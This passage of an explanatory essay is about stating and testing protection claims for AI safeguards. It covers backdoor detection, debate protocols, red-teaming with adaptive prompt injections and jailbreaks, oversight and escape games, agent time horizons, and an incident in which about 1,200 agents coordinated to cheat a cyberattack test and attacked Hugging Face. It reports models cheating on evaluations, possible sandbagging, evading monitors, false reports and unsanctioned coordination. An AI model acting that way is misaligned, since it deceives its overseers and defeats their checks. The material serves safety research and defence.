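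The result is different for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a family that includes a wide range of efficient computations. Under two cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the attacker changes the answer to just one input. One of the assumptions is that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with the length of the input, while the share of inputs that the attacker changes shrinks exponentially.

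The attacker faces the same restrictions in both results, and only the defender's computing power differs. A protection claim should therefore state the resources the defence needs as well as those the adversary has.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it finds signs that it is in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. They point out that a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's architecture and training data, so nothing guarantees that it is random. They are also wary of defences that relearn the model's behaviour from examples, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. However, a developer has the whole training record, which the defender in the game doesn't. These differences favour opposite sides, so neither the encouraging theorem nor the discouraging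 one settles whether developers can detect deceptive alignment.

### A weak judge and two strong debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which has won. In one of the paper's examples, one system, Alice, claims to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. She states the total and the count for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other system, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds only one number is left, and the judge, who has had to do only simple arithmetic so far, checks whether it is prime.

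Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE through debate if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, even if solving them takes exponential time. A judge who only checks one system's evidence can settle problems in NP, those whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. They describe these results only as analogies. Whether debate works with people depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested in each setting.

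The theorem gives the liar unlimited computing power, but it gives the honest debater the same power. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which can arise when both debaters are limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with another example about primes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor, which she can do without knowing the factors herself. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. But to find the false one he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

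One remedy is a protocol in which an honest debater limited to polynomial time beats a liar with unlimited time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents such protocols, and the number of human judgements they need does not grow with the length of the computation. However, the honest debater has to write out an argument that people could have checked step by step, given enough time.

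A number of judgements that "does not grow" can still be large. When people's judgements vary, the number needed depends on how much a small shift in those judgements could change the final answer. Even if the answer shifts no more than the judgements do, the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

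Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, avoids writing out the full argument. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives a probability for each, and Alice has to show where he is wrong and in which direction. Suppose one of *q* subclaims is false and neither debater can find it. Bob can give each subclaim a 1/*q* chance of being false, and Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities barely change the conclusion. Bob's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. His computation also includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

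The exact wording of such a condition matters even when there is a proof. An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator work contained an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the corrected definition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question instead of an average. In its example, Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. She says two-thirds do, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she relies on must then be unsound or fail to support the claim, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one at random. After 11 independent checks, the chance that he has missed every time is at most about 4%.

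If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single bad paper could overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses. When an argument has several levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of catching her in one debate shrinks with each level. With five levels like the two-thirds example, his chance is only guaranteed to be about 1 in 1,000, and he needs about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

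Results that rest on different limits can't be freely combined. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate. For a circuit of a million gates, 23 bits are enough. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't show that 23 bits are enough when the honest debater has limited computing power.

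Debaters also have to learn from people who sometimes misjudge debates. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, construct problems that debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge may be wrong in *k* rounds, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *d* times *k*. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for *k* corrupted ones, these add roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases, and the effect may be smaller in other problems. Still, a protection claim based on debate has to state how often the judge may be wrong and allow for an adversary that tries to cause those errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports some success with debate training, but it also says that debaters exploit the judge by default unless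 developers restrict them.

### A claim about false reports

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply these ideas to an AI research agent that might report false results to its developers. They would use debate training to keep the share of bad outputs below *ε*, then argue that this share can't cause unacceptable harm. They don't think anyone can make the full argument convincingly yet, partly because nobody knows how to rule out a model deliberately avoiding good strategies during training. Their *ε* is a share of outputs, not the chance that an adversary ever succeeds. If 1% of 1,000 reports are false, the developers receive ten false reports, which is acceptable only if ten can't do serious damage.

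The software company can make a narrower claim without debate. Its agents write code and report which tests the code passes. After the agents submit their reports, a random draw selects 20% of them, and a separate machine reruns the tests from those reports. The company stops all the agents as soon as it finds a false report. It decides that it could repair the damage from 19 false reports, but not from 20. If the draw and the reruns work properly, the chance of catching none of 20 false reports is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, however clever the agents are.

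The agents' abilities matter because they might tamper with the draw, break into the second machine, or write code that recognises the second machine and behaves differently there. The company wants *ε* to be 5% in total, so it can allow 3.8% for all of these possibilities and has to justify that figure with tests against its class B. It can safely add the two percentages even if the failures are correlated. Its claim could then read:

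> During any 30 days in our sealed test environment, we rerun the tests from a random 20% of our agents' reports on a separate machine and stop every agent when we find a false report. This protects us against up to 20 cooperating copies of an AI agent, each working at up to 10 times human speed, with skills up to those of the top 1% of professionals, and able to complete tasks that would take an expert up to a day. The agents may know exactly how the check works and read all our code, but they have no permission to change the checking system and cannot see the random draw before they submit their reports. We count the measure as defeated if, before we catch a false report, we accept 20 that list tests as passed when they would fail on a clean machine, and the chance of this is at most 5%. We make no claim about reports that are true but misleading, tests that check the wrong thing, agents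 with help from an employee, or agents that exceed any of these limits.

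## Test the claim against adversaries of several strengths

The company still has to justify the 3.8% chance it allows for agents that get around its check. Nobody can test every adversary in class B, so the company has to choose a stand-in, a human or AI attacker whose results represent the class.

Suppose each trial gives the stand-in a full 30 days to defeat the check. If the stand-in fails in all 78 independent trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that this attacker's chance of success is below 3.8%, because 0.962⁷⁸ is just under 0.05. If it succeeds once, the company needs 123 trials in total to support the same bound. The result describes only the attacker the company tested. Whether it is evidence about class B depends on how strong the stand-in was and how it attacked.

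### A stand-in at the class's ceiling

The stand-in should be at least as strong as the class allows on every limit. A weaker stand-in can refute the claim by succeeding, but its failure doesn't show that stronger members of the class would fail too. If the stand-in is stronger than the class allows, its failure supports the claim, though its success may not refute it. The stronger stand-in is the better choice for a company that wants to rely on passing the test.

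Testing at the ceiling can be expensive. Class B allows 20 copies at ten times human speed, which over 30 days comes to 6,000 days of expert work. No company will pay human testers for that much work. A company can instead run its own agents as attackers, or give human testers a head start that makes up for the missing time, such as a full plan of the checking system or the solution to the first step of an attack.

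The stand-in also needs the right skills. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had 22 AI models attack 29 others in more than 600 pairings. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) An attacker's success correlated most closely with its exam scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, though a correlation can't establish that. If they are right, a company that picks its stand-in by programming ability may get a poor attacker against a monitor that can be persuaded.

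A capable model that doesn't try is a weak stand-in for an adversary. Panfilov and colleagues first removed their attacker models' safety training, because models that keep it typically refuse to attack other models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) left one model out of a simulated escape game because it refused to play either the AI system or its monitor. Counting an escaping system's refusals as defeats would have made the monitors look better than they were.

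People and software find different weaknesses, so it is risky to rely on one kind of tester. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 29 scenarios. An automated search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts at each. In every scenario, at least one person in a public competition succeeded. But only three people tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75% while the other two did worse than the search. The meaning of "human testers could not break it" therefore depends heavily on how many testers there were and who they were. The project's claim covers every adversary in the class, so a company that uses several testers should report the best result any of them achieved, not their average.

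### Let the attacker study the defence

A protection claim assumes that the adversary chooses an attack after the defence is in place. Replaying a collection of old attacks doesn't test this, because those attacks came first and the designer may have built the defence with them in mind. The stand-in for the adversary should be adaptive, meaning that it knows how the defence works and changes its attack in response to what happens.

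Nasr and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking twelve published defences again. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI system reads. The defences used four approaches: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that depend on a secret. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers verified the attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes earned a high score without breaking the defence.

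This table gives the share of prompt injections that succeeded against two models doing office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the adaptive one is the automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
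| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack has a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so anyone who tested a defence with only this attack would credit it with resistance the model already has. The adaptive attack's success rate does vary with the defence. Spotlighting seems to help GPT-5 Mini but does almost nothing for Gemini, and Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger attack budget would bring the rate against GPT-5 Mini back up.

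Knowledge of the defence's design also raised the attack's success rate. Against MELON on a third model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. A designer who follows Shannon's maxim should report the 95% figure.

A test should also record how much less useful the defence makes the system, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise pass. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

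The study doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of designs in which the AI system plans its actions before it reads untrusted material. These designs suit fewer tasks, but their structure would have made the attacks fail in most scenarios. The researchers also gave the attacker generous computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. That difficulty is more useful to somebody who has named a capability class, and the study's records give some indication of it. Where the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence, which is few enough for an adversary whose resources are far from unbounded.

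### Plot failure against strength

Even an adaptive test, if it uses only one attacker, measures how often the safeguard fails at just one level of attacker strength. A reader concerned about a different adversary needs a curve showing the failure rate at each level.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted such curves for jailbreaks. Their attackers tried to get each target to answer 50 harmful requests, normally with up to 25 attempts at each. They took a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as its strength. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, the capability gap is

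*g* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

For the median target, the share *p* of requests on which the attacker succeeded follows

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.73*g* − 0.79.

An attacker that scores the same as its target has a gap of 0 and succeeds on about 31% of requests. With a gap of 1, such as when the attacker scores 82% and the target 62%, it succeeds on 72%. With a gap of −1, it succeeds on 7%. So a company that tests with an attacker one unit too weak could measure a 7% success rate when the adversary it named would achieve 31%.

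The curve doesn't fit every model. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of how Meta trained them. A company therefore has to fit a curve to its own measure rather than take its failure rate from someone else's curve.

Panfilov and colleagues also use the formula to forecast how human testers will do against future models. They treat a person as an attacker who scores 89.8%. By the formula, this person would succeed on 11% of requests against a model that scores 95%, and on about 2% against one that scores 98%. The forecast may underestimate people, who learn from one attempt to the next and share what they find. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and a single exam score is a poor description of such a group.

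Engels and colleagues look at the opposite problem, a weaker AI system overseeing a stronger one. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the overseer's rating is *d* points lower, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

which is 50% for equal players and about 9% for a 400-point deficit. Each model has one rating as an overseer, or Guard, and another as the adversary, whom the researchers, like MadHatter, call Houdini. They then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

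The models played four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposing debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrates what happens.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability | What happens as models become more capable |
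|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, the overseer faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | The judge improves, the debaters stay level |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, the adversary faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | The monitor improves, the adversary stays about level |

Engels and colleagues did not observe these success rates directly, but calculated them from straight lines fitted to the ratings, assuming that the ratings never level off. They also assumed a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and the table uses the number of steps that gives the best overall chance. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the other games' rates, but hardly better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acts at random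 almost never wins.

The trends may matter more to a designer than the rates. Mafia and Backdoor Code have similar rates at 400 points, but if both sides gain the same amount of general ability, the overseer's position improves in Mafia and worsens in Backdoor Code. A report that gave only the rate at 400 points would not show this difference.

In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot. The software company should therefore measure separately how often its stand-in mounts a working attack and how often a working attack gets past the check. If only the first rate rises with the stand-in's ability, a better reviewer may not be the company's greatest need.

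### Put a price on the attack

Another way to measure an adversary's strength is by the money it takes to find a successful attack. The American non-profit FAR.AI used this measure on four companies' flagship models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains.

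| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lower bound of $14,000 and a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain, cyberattacks. Both costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

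The two sets of attacks use the same techniques and differ in the skill of whoever combined them, so they give two points on a curve of attack success against attacker skill. From random search to the expert's attacks, the share that were universal rises from 6% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found the right weak spots but greatly understated how weak they were. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, it ranked the success rates in almost the same order as the expert's attacks did.

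A price is easy to compare with the budgets in RAND's capability classes. The costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are well within the $1,000 budget of OC1, an amateur. The bound for the other two models is above the $10,000 budget of OC2, a professional working alone. This does not show that those two models withstand OC2, because FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which cost too much to run on this scale, and a professional with several weeks would adapt.

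### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attacker is weak, and the result looks the same. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust, only show that the testers' best efforts failed to break it.

Despite the zeros in FAR.AI's results, many attacks could still succeed. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If one in 1,000 were a universal jailbreak, there would be at least 100,000 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 37% of the time.

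The grading could also undercount successes. In a check against human reviewers, FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the responses the reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, just above the 75% bar. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, it would score 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks cleared the bar in biology against an earlier Grok model. Still, finding no universal attacks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyberattacks, where the graders missed 11%.

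Extending a curve carries a different risk. Panfilov and colleagues' curve closely predicted results for leading commercial models that they had not used to fit it, but every one of those models scored higher than every attacker. The check therefore supports the curve where the attacker is weaker than its target, while a designer worried about future adversaries needs to know what happens when the attacker is stronger. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained specially for attacking could do much better than its exam score suggests.

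A flat curve isn't necessarily reassuring either. In Wargames, more capable adversaries didn't escape more often. This might mean that extra ability doesn't help against a monitor, but it seems just as likely that the game gave better adversaries little chance to show their ability, since the models only described what they would do and all used roughly similar strategies.

When no attacker is strong enough to reach the ceiling, a developer can instead weaken the defender. The software company could replace its monitor with progressively less capable models, attack each one with its best stand-in, and measure how quickly the failure rate rises as the gap in ability widens. Panfilov's and Engels's groups both created large gaps partly by using weaker defenders. The method assumes that a given gap has the same effect at every level of ability, and the early Llama models give reason to doubt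 this. The company can therefore use the result to decide how much margin to leave, but not to claim protection against a class it has never tested. If its best stand-in matches only class A, it should claim protection only against class A.

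## Measure where current AI systems stand and date the claim

A barrier that stops every adversary in class B should still stop them in ten years if nobody weakens it, but the set of AI systems in class B will change. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gave missing capabilities as the main reason its researchers believed that AI systems did not pose catastrophic risks. That reason can stop being true when a developer trains a better model, even if the safeguards stay the same. A protection claim therefore needs a measurement of the systems it covers and a date by which somebody must measure again.

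### How METR measures task length

The best-known measurement is the time horizon from METR, an independent research group that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As with Ngo's *t*, task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the AI system takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its figures, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The human baseline for a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, though METR relies on estimates where it has no reliable timings. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

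P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the horizon measure and reported that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval: 8.5 to 55 hours).

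METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, this is because only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Once a model solves most of the shorter tasks, the position of the curve depends heavily on those five, and one faulty task would remove a fifth of the evidence at that length. Longer tasks would help, but paying several experts to spend a month on each is expensive. The problem remained in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

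The human times are uncertain too. In the forum analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

The baselines also describe people who are new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. An engineer who knows the system might need much less time. If the software company asks its own engineers how long they would take to break out of its test environment, their estimate will probably be lower than the one METR's method would give. The company can't treat that difference as a safety margin, because its agents have read the same code as the engineers.

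### Count the steps of a whole attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests agents on network ranges, which are networks for practicing attacks. A complete attack on one of these ranges takes 32 steps. This tests whether an agent can link steps together, which RAND's scores and the Common Criteria points hardly measure.

Counting the steps an agent completes gives earlier warning than counting complete attacks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of passing each step of a 32-step attack, independently of the others, and stops at its first failure. It finishes the attack in 3% of runs if that chance is 90%, in 19% if it is 95%, and in 52% if it is 98%. A project that counted only complete attacks might see almost none for several generations of models and then a great many.

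Steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step can block an agent that passes all the others. A project should therefore record which step stops its agents as well as how many they complete. If every run ends at the same step, the other 31 give little protection, and the project needs to know whether the next model can pass that one. The range should also resemble the network the project wants to protect. An unmonitored range makes an attack look easier than it would be against an alert security team. If the range is unfamiliar to the agent, the attack may look harder than it would be for an agent that works on the real network every day.

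### Bring out what the model can do

A low score may reflect a poor test rather than a weak model, so testers try to bring out everything a model can do, which is called elicitation. METR first runs a model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses the software that connects the model to its tools and fixes failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the small units of text that models process. A company that tests its agents with less computing time than they have in actual use will underrate them.

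Cheating can distort the score in either direction. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

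| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doublings left before 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.8 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | None |

METR considers none of these figures robust. For instance, leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals in software and research.

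An employer who wants to know whether a model can do the work can reasonably count cheating as failure. For someone designing a barrier, this scoring hides the most relevant evidence, because a model that cheats has found a way around a restriction. Counting cheating as success is also misleading, because a model that cheats its way to an answer in ten minutes hasn't shown that it could have done the 20 hours of work. The company should record every cheat separately and estimate how long a skilled person would have needed to find it.

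A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would first have to recognise that it was being tested, and recent models are getting better at that. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on one group of biological tests fell slightly, and the blogger wondered whether it was sandbagging, but the quoted passages don't establish that it was.

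METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A good score earned without cheating shows that a model has an ability, but a model can have the ability and still score badly. The upper limit of the adversary class therefore has to be set some margin above the measured ability.

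There is no standard way to set that margin. One starting point is the gain from the latest round of elicitation. If another week of work on the agent's tools raises its horizon from 8 hours to 12, further work will probably raise it again. If three different teams get the same score, the company can use a smaller margin for missed ability, but it still needs one for concealment, because a sandbagging model could give all three teams the same result.

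### Work out the expiry date

The company's class C ends at tasks that take an expert a month, or about 160 working hours. If the best AI system has a horizon of *h* hours and the horizon doubles every *D* days, the system reaches that limit after

*D* × log₂(160/*h*) days.

Reaching that from 16 hours takes 3.3 doublings. The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes. The 89-day figure comes from the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January and covers models released since 2024. The 207-day figure is close to the seven months in the original paper, whose trend starts in 2019. A doubling time of four months falls between the two. The table counts from 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview, and includes both ends of METR's interval.

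| Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings left | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.2 | 12 months (May 2027) | 17 months (October 2027) | 29 months (October 2028) |
| 16 hours | 3.3 | 10 months (February 2027) | 13 months (June 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) |
| 55 hours | 1.5 | 4.5 months (September 2026) | 6 months (November 2026) | 10 months (March 2027) |

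The nine dates span two years, and two had passed by the end of November 2026. The company should plan around the early dates if it couldn't recover from being late. It may already need a new measurement before it can say that the best systems are still within class C.

Uncertainty about the starting point matters more here than uncertainty about the measured trend. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would shift the February 2027 date by about a month. A factor of 2.3 in the horizon would shift the date by three and a half months. If the company allows that factor for the human times and another factor of two for ability its testers missed, the 16-hour horizon becomes about 74 hours. At 89 days per doubling, as of May, only 100 days would have been left.

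The formula also assumes that the next doubling will be like the previous ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth may have been unusually easy. The step from 16 hours to 160 is also tenfold, but there are too few tasks that long to know how hard it will be.

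Progress may also be getting faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports this estimate and adds that much of the acceleration came from unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Public measurements therefore lag behind the strongest systems. If a four-month doubling time shrank by the same factor, 3.3 doublings would take seven months instead of 13.

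That isn't a forecast, because the estimate uses an index of benchmark scores rather than time horizons and covers only one company. Outsiders also can't fully check it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which a co-founder called proprietary. The estimate is still a reason to measure more often.

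How the company should use the date depends on whose system the claim concerns. If the adversary is the company's own agent, the agent doesn't improve until somebody changes it, so the claim holds until the company installs a model that exceeds the specified class. The date is then mostly useful for planning when the company will need a stronger barrier for the models it wants to buy. If the adversary is an outsider using the best model available, the date applies whatever the company does. An employee of an AI developer may have access to that model months before the public does.

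### Why a 50% success rate is the wrong threshold

The dates given so far are for when a system would succeed at half of 160-hour tasks. A company that must prevent every escape needs to know when the chance of one first becomes unacceptable, which is much earlier.

The curve gives a rough idea of how much earlier. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, *b* is then 1, so the formula becomes

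P(success) = 1 / (1 + *t*/16).

At 160 hours this gives 1/11, or about 9%. A system whose horizon is a tenth of the class's limit might therefore already complete one in 11 tasks at that limit, and 20 independent attempts at that rate would have an 85% chance of at least one success. If the company would accept at most a 1% chance of success per attempt, the horizon has to stay below 160/99, or about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's o3 had already exceeded that in 2025.

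These figures extrapolate the curve into a range where METR has almost no data. An average of 9% also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. On tasks of around two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent might defeat the company's barrier every time or never, so the company has to attack its own barrier to find out.

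METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% success, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. That figure would help someone who wants to rely on an agent, but a barrier's designer needs the task length at which an agent still succeeds 1% of the time. Measuring that would take very long tasks and hundreds of attempts at each.

Naam uses evidence from inside AI companies to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) likewise found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects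 of its own employees.

The gap matters less for a barrier than for an employer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, success fell only from 46% to 35% as the tasks doubled in length. A curve of the same form through those two points, taking each band at its geometric midpoint, gives about 6% at 160 hours, not far below the 9% from METR's benchmark. The same calculation with the March figures gives 0.5%. Two points can't support a precise forecast so far outside the data, but they show how a system that is unreliable at ordinary work could still be a dangerous adversary. The rise from March to October also suggests that the chance of a rare success can grow much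 faster than the ordinary success rate.

OpenAI's averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI agents exceeded what their testers had planned for, mainly because there were many of them and they coordinated. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at cyberattacks. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed environment for running software, and was supposed to stay isolated from the others. In effect, the test assumed many adversaries, each working alone.

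About 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved, according to Ryan Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by the technology company noze, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They apparently attacked it to learn how the scoring worked.

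These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a surprise, and called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

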